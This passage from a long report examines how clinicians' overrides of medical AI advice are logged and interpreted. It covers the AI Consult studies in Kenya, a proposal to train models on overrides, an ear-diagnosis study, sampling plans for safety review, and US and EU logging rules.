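After acknowledging a red warning, the clinician can change her plan or keep it. If she changes it, the model checks the notes again and may return a milder colour. Penda's main measure was the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which at least one section was still red at its last check. Korom and colleagues don't describe a box where clinicians could enter a reason, and they point out that a red warning may remain because the clinician didn't see it, didn't read it or decided against it.

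Penda and OpenAI studied almost 40,000 visits between January and April 2025. Half the clinicians in each clinic, chosen at random, had the tool. For the others, the software ran in "shadow mode", checking their notes and storing its warnings without displaying them. The researchers could therefore measure how often red warnings stayed unresolved when clinicians couldn't see them, a record the TREWS comparison lacked.

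At first, between 35% and 40% of visits ended in red in both groups, so the compulsory pop-up had made little difference. This was partly because the software was slow and the red warnings didn't appear reliably. Penda fixed these problems, appointed enthusiastic colleagues as coaches, and told clinicians their own left-in-red rates and how they ranked against their peers. The rate then fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it.

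Clinicians with the tool also made fewer mistakes. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had AI Consult. After the first month, their errors were 32% less common in history-taking, 10% in the choice of tests, 16% in diagnosis and 13% in treatment. During the first month, the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were 6% and 4%, too small to distinguish from chance.

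These ratings depend on what clinicians wrote down. By the end of the study, notes from clinicians with the tool typically had about 600 characters, compared with 490 for the others, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. The physicians also agreed only moderately about what counted as an error. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

### What an unresolved red warning meant

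The colours did carry information. The physicians' ratings show how often they found an error in visits that ended with each colour:

| Final colour | Error in diagnosis | Error in treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% |
| Green | 21% | 34% |

But the physicians found no diagnostic error in more than half of the visits where the diagnosis warning stayed red, so a manager who treated every unresolved warning as a mistake would often be wrong. One clinician complained that the tool gave a red warning for prescribing injections even after the notes explained that the patient was vomiting everything. The rate of errors in choosing tests did not differ significantly with the warning's final colour.

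A resolved warning is ambiguous too. Michigan Public (2026) interviewed Njeri, a clinical officer who credits AI Consult with helping her catch an infant's heart defect she would otherwise have missed. In the left-in-red rate, a catch like that would count the same as a visit where the clinician only had to add a forgotten temperature.

Clinicians could also rate the advice with a thumbs up or thumbs down. They rated 19,493 of 155,450 responses, and 94.5% of those ratings were positive. Clinicians may have thought less of the advice they left unrated, or they may have been too busy to rate it. About 13% of ratings were negative in the first two weeks, while Penda was still rewriting the model's instructions, and between 4% and 7% were negative in later weeks.

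The gaps in the log mattered most in the case of an infant who died. The infant came in early in the study with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, and AI Consult produced several red warnings that advised rechecking the child's breathing and giving oxygen. Reviewers couldn't tell whether the clinician had seen the warnings, because Penda wasn't yet tracking acknowledgements. A record of acknowledgement could have counted heavily against a clinician who had read the advice, or cleared one who never received it.

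A young adult with chest pain also died, after seeing a clinician who did not have the tool. The software was running in shadow mode and had stored several red warnings about the patient's heart and lungs. Anyone who finds those warnings later needs to know that the clinician could not see them.

### The randomised trial of AI Consult

A smaller study, designed to measure patient outcomes, followed almost immediately. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report a trial at all 16 clinics between April and July 2025, with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. *Nature Medicine* published the paper on 26 June 2026, according to NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026). The researchers again assigned clinicians at random, but added no incentives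 to use the tool.

Within 14 days, treatment had failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult and 2.0% of the other patients. Failure included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial was large enough to detect a halving of failures, so a dramatic benefit is unlikely, but a modest one is possible. Experts rated the diagnoses and treatment plans in the notes more highly when clinicians had the tool.

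For disagreement, the most useful part is a review of 1,000 red warnings by a panel of Kenyan family physicians. The panel considered the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918 cases. Clinicians followed it fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. A log with only "accepted" and "overridden" would have misclassified the partial responses, which were more than half of the cases.

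The panel judged the clinician's decision justified in 284 cases and unjustified in 716. Clinicians rejected the advice outright in only 232 cases, so in at least 484 of the unjustified cases the clinician had followed some or all of it. Agweyu and colleagues don't report what reasons the clinicians would have given.

### What each system made compulsory

| System | What the clinician had to do | What she could skip | What is missing as a result |
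|---|---|---|---|
| PRAIM | Accept or reject a warning once it appeared | Using the AI software for that scan | Answers from radiologists who used another viewer |
| TREWS | Apparently nothing | The evaluation | Answers to 11% of alerts |
| AI Consult | View and acknowledge red warnings | Changing the plan, opening yellow advice, rating the advice | The reason a warning stayed red |

When clinicians must acknowledge a warning, the log is nearly complete but shows only that the pop-up appeared and that someone closed it. PRAIM prompted radiologists for a decision after they had given their own reading, so an acceptance meant that the radiologist had changed her assessment. Its counts are therefore the clearest of the three. But the prompt appeared only to radiologists who had chosen to use the software on that scan, and the researchers had to rework their analysis to account for that choice.

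TREWS shows that clinicians will answer most alerts without being locked out of the record. Requiring an answer would have filled in the missing 11%, though perhaps with entries like those the Saudi hospitals collected. Letting clinicians choose when to answer caused a different problem, because the speed of their answers was used to judge whether the alert saved lives.

Penda got its most useful measure by having the model check the notes again. Clinicians had no form to fill in, but the model's check also determined whether their response to a warning counted as proper. A clinician who is right to ignore a mistaken warning stays in red, and Penda was sending clinicians their rankings on this measure. The best tenth cut the rate at which they stayed in red from 20% to zero. In the later trial, the panel judged that 42 of the 1,000 red warnings contained advice that was at least somewhat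 unsafe or inappropriate. Following that advice could also have improved a clinician's ranking.

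## A 2026 proposal to train AI on overrides, and what an override proves

Penda used its record of red warnings to coach and rank clinicians. A developer could instead retrain the model on such records, treating each override as a correction. In *Learning from Disagreement*, published in April 2026, Prabhjot Singh and colleagues at the company Altitude describe how this might work for long-term illnesses such as heart failure. They argue that hospitals are wrong to see overrides as failures, because a clinician who rejects advice and does something else has given an expert opinion on what the patient needed.

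The paper offers a mathematical framework and a software design, but no results from real patients. It grew out of Altitude's work on a single platform, and Singh and colleagues say validation is under way. The override rates in their worked examples are illustrative.

### How an override becomes training data

The method comes from preference learning, a common way to train language models. People compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. From many such choices, developers fit a reward model, which gives each possible answer a score, and then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers. The usual formula turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

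chance of preferring A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Developers look for the scores that make the recorded choices most likely.

In the main example from Singh and colleagues, software advises a primary-care clinician to start a patient with heart failure on an SGLT2 inhibitor, a type of drug that cuts hospital admissions for heart failure by about a quarter. The clinician refers the patient to a cardiologist instead. This adds one entry to the training data, "referral preferred to drug", for a patient in that condition. The developer learns more when a clinician changes a recommendation than when they simply reject it. If the clinician prescribes the drug at half the dose, the advice was nearly right, and the entry shows which way to adjust it.

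To train on an override, the developer has to compare the AI's recommendation with what the clinician did instead. A CDS Hooks feedback message would not be enough, because it reports the override but not the clinician's alternative.

The score also depends on how the clinic earns its money. A referral brings in fees if insurers pay for each visit, but if they pay for results, it may only delay treatment. The reward model mixes clinical and economic value, so its highest-scoring action is not necessarily the best one for the patient.

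### Five reasons for rejecting the same advice

Singh and colleagues don't want every override to change the reward model. They distinguish five kinds, each with its own remedy:

| Kind of override | Example | What the developer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The patient has told the clinician about missed tablets, which the record doesn't mention | The patient data that the software uses |
| Judgement | An experienced doctor has the same data and disagrees | The reward model |
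| Workflow | The clinician agrees but has no time to explain the drug today | Nothing |
| Protocol | The clinic requires a cardiologist's approval | The software's data on local rules |
| Capability | The clinician has never started a patient on this drug | The estimate of the clinician's capability |

For the sepsis alert on the surgical ward, this sorting determines what the developer should change. Dr A dismissed the alert because a late dose of painkiller explained the patient's fast pulse. If the model had no data on late doses, her override was a matter of context, and the developer should add those data. Otherwise it was a matter of judgement, and the developer should lower the score for such patients.

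Clinicians don't label their overrides this way, so another program has to infer which kind each one is. It would use the alternative the clinician chose, her past overrides, any reason she gave and her colleagues' responses. If 85% of highly rated colleagues accept advice that she rejects, the program is more likely to classify her override as "capability". That is often sensible, but if she is the only person who has noticed a fault, the program would discount the report that a safety reviewer most needs.

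### Suppression bias

Suppose the heart-failure drug is the right recommendation, but only 15 of 50 clinicians accept it. The other 35 refer the patient to a cardiologist because they don't feel able to start the drug themselves. A reward model that counts all clinicians equally will score referral above the drug, and the software will stop recommending the drug. Singh and colleagues use the term "suppression bias" for this loss of correct but difficult advice when most clinicians lack the skill to follow it.

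They propose to fit a second model that rates each clinician's capability in each field of medicine, written κ, from 0 to 1. Each response then gets a weight of β₀ + β₁κ in training. Everyone gets the basic weight β₀, and β₁ sets how much capability adds. The paper gives no values for either, and the result depends on them. The table takes κ as 0.2 for the 35 clinicians, as in the paper, and assumes 0.9 for the other 15:

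| Weight of each response | Total for referral | Total for the drug | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 15 | Referral |
| 1 + κ | 42 | 28.5 | Referral |
| 1 + 5κ | 70 | 82.5 | Drug |

The drug wins only if β₁ is more than about three times β₀. Singh and colleagues' claim that their framework is "robust to suppression bias by construction" is too strong.

The capability ratings could also reinforce a bias in the reward model. The developer rates clinicians by how well the model predicts their choices, uses the ratings to refit the model, and repeats. If the model starts out favouring referral, it will predict the 35 clinicians' choices well, and the developer will rate them as the capable ones. A new platform could start with this bias because the design gives all overrides equal weight for the first four to eight weeks.

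Singh and colleagues recognise that this is circular. They would check the finished model against patients' outcomes and start again if its preferred actions were associated with worse outcomes. But this check has the same problem as the TREWS mortality figures, because clinicians may refer the sicker patients. They say developers need statistical methods to separate causation from correlation, but leave those methods to others.

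The proposal also describes a failure that the override log can't reveal. Once the software stops making a recommendation, nobody can accept or override it, so no new data can show that dropping it was a mistake. Meanwhile, the override rate falls, which looks like progress. As a safeguard, the proposal suggests monitoring the recommendations that the software no longer makes and bringing some back for testing.

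Supervisors would see the capability ratings too, on a dashboard meant to guide training and support. A clinician who knows that an override could lower her rating has a reason to accept advice she doubts.

### What 104 rejections were worth

The proposal assumes that capable clinicians are usually right when they reject advice. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to test this, though for diagnosis rather than treatment. Thirteen clinicians at a hospital in Seoul each examined 100 pictures of diseased or treated ears and classified each picture as chronic otitis media (here, a hole in the eardrum), fluid behind the eardrum, or neither. They did this once without the AI and again three months later with its answers shown. Two experienced ear specialists had supplied the correct answers, and the AI's answers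 matched theirs on 95 of the 100 pictures.

In 499 of the 1,300 readings, the clinician's first diagnosis differed from the AI's. The clinician then adopted the AI's answer in 395 cases and rejected it in 104. If a developer had treated each rejection as a correction, the new labels would have been as follows:

| Clinicians | Rejections | Right labels | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 professors | 26 | 11 (42%) | 15 |
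| 5 senior residents | 30 | 14 (47%) | 16 |
| 5 junior residents | 48 | 8 (17%) | 40 |
| All | 104 | 33 (32%) | 71 |

More than two-thirds of the labels would have been wrong. With three possible diagnoses, the clinician and the AI could both be wrong, but according to the published counts, this happened in at most seven of the 71 cases. In the other 64 or more, the AI had been right, and retraining would have pushed it away from the correct answer.

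Every group of clinicians was wrong in more than half of its rejections, so no weighting of the groups, such as favoring senior staff, could have raised the share of correct labels above 47%. Individual clinicians may have done better, and Singh and colleagues propose rating clinicians individually. Their method also learns from acceptances, which were much more accurate. But even with acceptances included, the clinicians' final answers were right in 412 of the 499 disputed readings, compared with at least 443 for the AI's own answers.

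### Why overrides on a ward may be better

The study's design favored the AI. Yi and colleagues had trained it on pictures from the same hospital. They also left out every picture on which the two specialists disagreed, and those may have been the ones where a clinician could have corrected the AI. The readers saw one still image and could not question or examine the patient, so they had none of the private information that leads to a context override.

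Some of the rejections may not have been responses to the AI. The readings were three months apart, and clinicians don't always give the same answer twice. In 33 readings, a clinician whose first diagnosis was correct and matched the AI's switched to a wrong one the second time, which the AI's advice can hardly explain.

Overriding the AI also required no extra work in the study. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a doctor who judges a lump in the thyroid to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. To override the tool, the doctor has to document the decision, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy. These doctors may override only when they are sure, which would make their overrides more reliable than those in Seoul. They may also accept advice they think is wrong, and the log would not record those disagreements.

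The AI's accuracy matters at least as much. When the Seoul clinicians first disagreed with the AI, they went on to reject about 15% of its correct answers and 70% of its wrong ones, so they distinguished good advice from bad fairly well. Most of their rejections were still mistakes, because the AI was right in nearly nine out of ten disagreements. Suppose clinicians with the same habits used a weaker AI that was right in only half of 1,000 disagreements. They would reject 75 correct answers and 350 wrong ones, so the AI would be wrong in 82% of the overrides, compared with roughly 36% in Seoul. A reviewer therefore needs a good idea of how accurate the AI is before judging what an override proves.

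### Errors that nobody overrides

The Seoul clinicians replaced their own diagnosis with the AI's in 395 cases, and 379 of those (95.9%) ended with the right answer. In the other 16, the clinician adopted the AI's mistake. In nine more readings, the clinician made the same mistake as the AI before seeing its answer and was still wrong afterward. A review of overrides would miss both groups, which together make up about 25 of the 65 readings in which the AI was wrong.

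Even some professors who had correctly chosen "neither" changed their diagnosis to a disease after seeing the AI's answer. Yi and colleagues mention automation bias as a possible reason. The advice still helped more than it hurt, as readers corrected 384 errors and changed 46 right answers to wrong ones across all the readings.

The number of wrong acceptances was small partly because the AI made few mistakes. *When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes two experiments in which the AI gave worse advice. In Lahore, 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI worked through six written cases. Those who received only accurate suggestions averaged 84.9% on a diagnostic reasoning score, compared with 73.3% for those who received errors in three of the suggestions. In an American study of 457 clinicians, systematically biased predictions lowered diagnostic accuracy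 by 11.3 percentage points compared with the clinicians' unaided accuracy. Hospitals therefore have more need to review the recommendations their clinicians accepted when the AI is less accurate.

A clinician's acceptance also doesn't show that the AI influenced the decision. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, some clinicians felt more confident because the AI supported a plan they already had, and others adopted its plan because they had none. Many agreed with it but said it hadn't affected their decision.

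### A sampling plan for safety review

A hospital that wants to know how often its AI is wrong should therefore draw random samples of both accepted and overridden outputs. It can examine a larger share of the overrides, where errors are more common, as long as it scales each sample back up to the group it came from. Here is an invented month:

| Clinician's response | AI outputs | Reviewed | AI wrong in the sample | Estimated AI errors |
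|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overridden | 800 | 200 | 90 (45%) | 360 |
| Accepted | 9,200 | 300 | 6 (2%) | 184 |
| Total | 10,000 | 500 | 96 | 544 |

The AI was wrong in an estimated 5.4% of all outputs, and a review of overrides alone would have missed a third of the errors. The estimate for acceptances is rough, because six errors in 300 cases are compatible with a true rate from about 0.9% to 4.3%, or between 85 and 395 errors in the month. The hospital can narrow the range by pooling several months or reviewing more cases.

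Reviewers should separately sample the outputs that nobody responded to and the patients for whom the AI raised no alarm. Random samples can miss a rare fault, so someone should also read all the free-text comments. Such comments exposed the broken alert rules at Partners HealthCare.

The reviewers need evidence of the correct answer other than the clinician's response. Ideally, two specialists would judge each case without seeing the AI's or the clinician's conclusion. If the specialists disagree, the hospital should record the case as uncertain and ask a third specialist or wait for further tests. Dropping the case would make the AI look better than it is. The Assess-AI registry compares AI output with signed reports, which takes less work, but radiologists who have already seen the output are not independent judges of it.

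Later events can help settle the diagnosis, but clinicians' decisions affect those events, as with the rejected warnings in the German screening programme. On a surgical ward, a patient who gets antibiotics and recovers may have had early sepsis or no infection, so reviewers would also need blood cultures and the rest of the chart.

Finally, the hospital should calculate the rates separately for each site and each version of the model. An average over three hospitals can hide one where the laboratory data arrive late, and an average over two versions can hide a bad update. The override rate becomes much more informative when reviewers set it beside the error rate from the samples:

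| Override rate | AI error rate | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls | The model has improved |
| Falls | Steady or rising | Clinicians are checking less |
| Rises | Rises | An update, or a change in the patients or data, has made the model worse |
| Rises | Steady | New staff, a change to the alert or a loss of trust |

### When there is no right answer to check

A sampling plan works for diagnoses that specialists can establish. But a clinician and an AI system can agree on the diagnosis and differ over the treatment. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) discusses an invented case of a 75-year-old patient with a small blood clot in the lung, kidney disease and a history of gut bleeding. The AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners. The physician, Dr Parker, prefers to monitor the patient without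 drugs. Guidelines don't settle the question, because some small clots may need no treatment and blood thinners can cause serious bleeding.

Each recommendation has good grounds. The AI's advice rests on the scan and on the results of treatment in many similar patients. Dr Parker has examined the patient, who looks stable and is afraid of blood thinners after a bad experience with them. Dr Parker can't see how the AI weighed the evidence, and the AI has no data on the patient's fears. Both recommendations are cautious, but one guards against the clot and the other against a bleed.

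Pozzi and colleagues consider three general rules for such cases and find all of them too crude. One rule is that the clinician defers to the AI because its developers trained and tested it on several experts' opinions. They object that good average performance doesn't make the AI an authority on a particular patient, and that published claims of superhuman accuracy are often inflated. Another rule lets the clinician overrule the AI. This keeps responsibility clear, but the guidelines that require it rarely specify when the clinician should overrule. A clinician who did so in every disagreement would get little benefit from the software.

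The remaining rule, which Kempt and Nagel proposed in 2022, is to ask a second physician when the clinician and the AI disagree. The two physicians can at least exchange reasons, but this takes time that a patient with a clot may not have, and the second physician may suggest yet another treatment. The rule also leaves cases of agreement unexamined, although the clinician and the AI may both be wrong. Pozzi and colleagues borrow the term "false confirmation" for such shared errors, and the Seoul study contained at least nine of them.

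They think a standard protocol for all disagreements would be a mistake, and recommend finding out what each disagreement is about. The clinician and the AI may be drawing on different evidence, weighing the same evidence differently or serving different values. Depending on the answer, the clinician could repeat a test, look for missing information, adjust a dose or ask the patient which risk matters more. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* argues for a "structured procedural framework", but lets the method vary with the clinical setting. It holds that the clinician must remain responsible, since patients can't be expected to settle disagreements between a doctor and an AI.

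The ear study is a problem for critics of deference. Clinicians were right 90% of the time when they used their own judgement alongside the AI, but would have been right 95% of the time if they had simply copied it. Pozzi and colleagues accept that an AI result can sometimes stand alone, as in some eye screening, but regard this as the exception. Deference is easiest to defend when the clinician has no information that the AI lacks, so it is harder to defend for Dr Parker, who has plenty.

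Clinicians may also override for reasons that have little to do with evidence. For *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease*, Drogt, Jongsma and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 Dutch cardiologists and 20 patients in 2020 and 2021 about a planned tool for ruling out heart disease. One cardiologist would always overrule the tool on a gut feeling that something was wrong. Others said they would rely on it if it confirmed their intuition. Overrides by such doctors would mainly show how certain they had been beforehand. Gut feeling can reflect years of experience, but Drogt and colleagues point out that it can also reflect bias about how heart disease looks in particular patients.

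Dr Parker might prescribe a short course of blood thinners, which carries a lower risk of bleeding than the full dose the AI recommended. The AI's advice would then have moved her from no treatment to some treatment. But a log that compares only the advice with the prescription would show her moving away from the AI's advice, and preference learning would turn this into "short course preferred to full dose". To capture what happened, the software would have to ask for her plan before showing its own, and then record that the patient's fear of bleeding had influenced the decision.

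## What United States and European Union rules require to be logged

A hospital can't sample its overrides unless it has kept a list of them, and following American or European rules won't reliably produce one. The American requirement to collect clinicians' feedback covers alerts built from written rules but not trained models. The European Union's AI Act covers trained models, but its logging articles don't expressly require a medical system to record what the clinician did with the advice.

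### How American certification works

The main US rule on this subject applies to software, not to hospitals. Under ONC's certification programme, accredited laboratories test record systems against set criteria. ONC can order a maker to correct a faulty product, and can suspend or end the product's certification.

Certification is voluntary for software makers, but hospitals and doctors need certified software for certain programmes of Medicare, the federal health insurance for older people. Almost all hospitals therefore have it. A 2021 survey, which ONC cites in a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2025), found certified record systems in 96% of hospitals and 78% of physicians' offices.

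Decision support has had its own criterion since 2012. A new version, set out in ONC's *Decision support interventions*, replaced the old one on January 1, 2025. The software must let users give feedback on a piece of advice and let a limited group of users export that feedback, with the intervention, action taken, user, date, location and, "if applicable", the user's comment.

Makers can read this in two ways. One could build software that creates an entry whenever a clinician responds to an alert, with or without a comment, which would produce a nearly complete list of overrides. Another could build a form that clinicians open when they have something to say, which would produce a collection of complaints.

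Ontada, which makes the iKnowMed record system for cancer clinics, offers a form for feedback on decision support. According to Ontada's *Submit feedback on Clinical Decision Support (CDS)*, the user clicks a question-mark icon, picks "Decision Support Feedback" from a menu and answers some questions. Staff with permission can read the submissions in a report. A doctor who dismisses an alert and goes on to the next patient would apparently add nothing to that report. Ontada presents the form as its way of meeting the certification requirement, and it may well be sufficient, but few busy doctors will go through a help menu to explain why an alert was wrong.

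The criterion also doesn't oblige a hospital to read the feedback, and it sets no period for keeping it.

### Why a trained model falls outside the feedback duty

The duty applies only to what ONC calls "evidence-based" decision support tools. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) describes these as tools built from rules, often based on consensus guidelines. ONC calls tools that learn relationships from data "predictive". The names are unfortunate, because a trained model can have much more evidence behind it than a written rule.

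Suppose the surgical ward has two sepsis alerts, one that fires when the patient's temperature, pulse and white cell count all pass fixed limits, and one from the trained model that gave the score of 0.74. Even if Dr A dismissed both for the same reason, certified software would be required to let her give feedback only on the fixed-limit alert.

Some tools are hard to classify as either rule-based or predictive. A risk score that adds up points for age and blood pressure looks like a rule on the screen, but the points may come from a statistical analysis of earlier patients. In its clarifications to the criterion, *decision support interventions*, ONC leaves it to developers to decide whether their products count as predictive. A developer's classification can therefore determine whether clinicians get a way to comment.

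According to an ONC explainer (2024), rule-based tools are also exempt if they use none of the eight kinds of data listed in the criterion, which include diagnoses, medications, allergies, laboratory results and vital signs. It is unclear whether the feedback duty covers drug-interaction and drug-allergy alerts, the subject of most research on overrides. A different criterion governs these alerts, and the 2025 wording mentions them separately, as something users have "in addition to" the tools they can activate.

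A maker can go further than the criterion and put the same feedback window on every alert, which might be simpler than maintaining one for only some. But certification doesn't guarantee this, so a hospital that wants feedback on its trained models has to check that the maker has done it.

### What ONC required for predictive models instead

For predictive models, the 2025 criterion focused on disclosure. Certified software had to support 31 facts about each model, which ONC calls source attributes. Many people call such a list a model card. The facts included who had built and funded the model, which patients it was meant for, what data it was trained on, its known risks, and how well it performed on patients outside the training data. The maker also had to analyse and reduce risks under eight headings, including validity, fairness and security.

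None of the 31 facts concerned what clinicians did with the model's advice, but they could still help someone interpret an override log. If thirty physicians dismiss the sepsis alert and mention steroids, a reviewer will want to know whether the maker trained the model on surgical patients, who often receive steroids. The reviewer might have found the answer quickly in a model card.

The most important facts might also have been missing, because the software could mark some as unavailable, including those on outside validation, performance at the hospital's own site and whether the model had improved patients' outcomes. The maker of the record system also had to supply the facts only for models that came from it. If a hospital bought its sepsis model elsewhere, the record system had to provide somewhere to enter the facts, but the hospital had to get them from the seller.

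### What HTI-5 changed

ONC released its HTI-5 final rule on October 26, 2026. The rule removes 14 certification criteria, revises seven, and postpones decisions on separate data-sharing rules, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. One of the revised criteria covers decision support. The duties to disclose source attributes and manage a model's risks end on December 28, according to Nonalgorithmic's blog post about the rule, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026).

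The feedback function almost certainly remains in the criterion under the final rule. In the proposed rule of December 2025, ONC kept the paragraph containing the function and changed only its letter, from (ii)(C) to (ii)(B), because ONC planned to delete the preceding paragraph. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) lists (iv), (v) and (vi) as the paragraphs the final rule removes, and the feedback function is in none of them. ONC did not propose to extend the function to predictive models.

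The final rule is also considerably narrower than the proposal, as Landi (2026) reports in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*. And American agencies normally can't use a final rule to remove something unless the public had a chance to comment on its removal. So the function is still there, and it still covers only rule-based tools.

The proposal would have done more damage to the audit log, which may be the only record of how a clinician responded to a trained model. ONC had planned to delete all the privacy and security criteria, including those that require certified software to log users' actions, protect the log from tampering and produce reports from it. Hospitals would still have had their own duties under HIPAA, but they could no longer have relied on certification to show that the software could produce the log. Pennic reports that the final rule preserved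 the basic privacy and security requirements. Whether an audit log includes dismissed alerts still depends on the product.

### ONC's reasons and the objections

ONC's most practical argument was that nobody used the model cards. Makers had told the agency that most clinicians lacked the time and technical background for them. ONC said it had seen no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had ever opened one. In 2024, it had predicted savings of up to $3 billion over ten years from sepsis detection alone, reasoning that better-informed hospitals would choose more accurate models. By the end of 2025, it had found no research suggesting this was happening.

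Makers also objected that the duties were unfair. In a letter quoted in ONC's proposal, they called it "simply unacceptable" to burden certified record software while other technology companies sold similar AI without the same requirements. ONC conceded that it lacks the power to treat similar products alike. It also cited President Trump's decision to revoke an earlier executive order on AI safety and tell agencies to reconsider actions that followed from it. But ONC had proposed the model cards more than six months before the earlier order was issued.

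The argument from missing evidence is weak because the cards had been in use for less than a year when ONC proposed to abolish them, and hospitals don't usually publish how they chose their software. A count of how often users opened the cards would have been much better evidence, and record systems could probably have supplied it.

A large majority of the public comments on this part of the proposal opposed it, according to Nonalgorithmic. Some argued that ONC had the wrong readers in mind, because doctors were unlikely to study a model's training data but the people who buy a hospital's software and monitor its safety might. ONC acknowledged that transparency has value but removed the requirement, arguing that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination in healthcare. Nonalgorithmic replies that many tools inside record systems fall outside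 the FDA's review, leaving only the discrimination rule to cover them.

The EHR Association (2026), which represents makers of record systems, welcomed the final rule in general terms. ONC's estimate of $1.55 billion in savings covers the whole rule, so it can't be used to work out what the AI requirements cost.

After the change, hospitals will have to get more of the background for override logs through their contracts. Nonalgorithmic advises them to write the 31 facts into their purchase agreements, ask for them again at every update, and keep their own record of overridden alerts, reversed outputs and the time each review took.

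The post illustrates what such a record can reveal with WISeR, a Medicare pilot in which software checks requests for certain treatments before Medicare agrees to pay. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them, so the reviewers approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. The public knows this only because the government kept records and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, sued to get them. The figures are totals, so they don't show why the reviewers disagreed with the software. The reviewers were also deciding about payment rather than treating patients.

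### Which medical AI the EU's AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires logging for "high-risk" systems. Most medical AI falls into that group through medical device law. If software counts as a medical device and an independent body must check it before sale, the AI in it is high-risk. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally needs such a check, so a commercial sepsis model or a tool that marks nodules on a scan would normally be high-risk. The Act separately lists systems for triaging emergency patients as high-risk.

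Many other tools fall outside:

| Tool | High-risk under the AI Act? |
|---|---|
| Trained sepsis model sold as a medical device | Normally yes |
| AI that triages emergency patients | Yes, listed by name |
| Drug alert that follows rules written entirely by people | Generally not AI under the Act |
| Model that a hospital builds for its own use | Probably not, if no independent body has to check it |
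| General chatbot that a doctor consults | Not if its maker doesn't intend it for medical use |

The US feedback requirement applies only to tools built from written rules, while the EU's AI Act covers trained models and generally excludes rule-based tools.

The high-risk duties aren't in force yet. They were due to apply to AI in medical devices from August 2, 2027, but amendments the EU agreed in 2026 moved the date to August 2, 2028. The new date for systems the Act lists by name, including those for emergency triage, is December 2, 2027. A product on the market before its date is exempt unless its maker later changes the design significantly, and it isn't clear when retraining a model would count as such a change.

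In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a group of products that the Act's high-risk requirements don't govern directly. If the proposal became law unchanged, any logging duty for medical AI would have to come from the medical device rules instead.

### Articles 12 and 19: logs that the system makes by itself

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be capable of recording events automatically throughout its life. These must include events that help people notice when the system may be dangerous or has changed substantially, help the maker monitor it after sale, and help the hospital monitor it in use.

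Article 12 has no list of minimum log contents for medical AI, so makers could reach different conclusions about what to record. For a sepsis model, a sensible log would include each score, the time, the model's version and any technical failure. One maker could argue that overrides belong there too, because a sudden rise in them is one of the more obvious signs that something has gone wrong. Another could decide that scores and error messages are enough.

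The same article does list what logs must contain for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. The article doesn't require logs of medical systems to record the human part of a decision in this way. Even for face recognition, the list doesn't include a person's reason for rejecting a match.

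Article 19 requires the maker to keep the logs under its control. The period must suit the system's purpose and be at least six months, unless other laws, particularly data-protection law, provide otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for hospitals.

Six months is short for a safety review. In the German breast-screening study, Eisemann and colleagues planned to wait two to three years before examining the rejected warnings. A hospital that deleted its logs after six months would no longer have the record of a warning when it learned that the woman had cancer. A period "appropriate to the intended purpose" arguably has to be longer for cancer screening, and a careful hospital would read it that way. Parties to a product-liability claim may also want the logs. But the logs contain data about patients and staff, and data-protection law discourages a hospital from keeping such data longer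 than it can justify.

### Article 14: the power to disregard an output

Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. The overseer should be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. They should also be able to stop the system, or decide in a particular case to "disregard, override or reverse the output".

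So the Act treats an override as a normal safeguard, but Article 14 does not require the clinician to explain it or the system to store it. Under Article 14, a radiologist could reject every nodule the software marks for a year and leave no record of the rejections.

That silence has some merit, because compulsory explanations can push clinicians towards accepting advice they doubt. If a hospital made overriding slow and unpleasant enough, its clinicians would formally have the power to override but not in practice. An optional comment box would fit Article 14 better than a compulsory form.

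### Article 26: what the hospital has to do

Article 26 of the Act sets out the duties of "deployers", the organisations that use an AI system. A hospital must follow the maker's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also monitor the system and keep any automatic logs that it controls. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health or safety, even when used as instructed, it must tell the maker and the authorities without undue delay and suspend use of the system.

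Clinicians' overrides could well be how a hospital learns that an AI system has a problem. If thirty physicians write that a sepsis model mistakes the effect of steroids for infection, and the charts support them, the hospital may have to report the problem and switch the model off. A hospital that never collected the comments would have less to report. The EU AI Act's duty to monitor should prevent hospitals from deliberately staying ignorant in this way, but the Act leaves much of the detail of monitoring to the maker's instructions.

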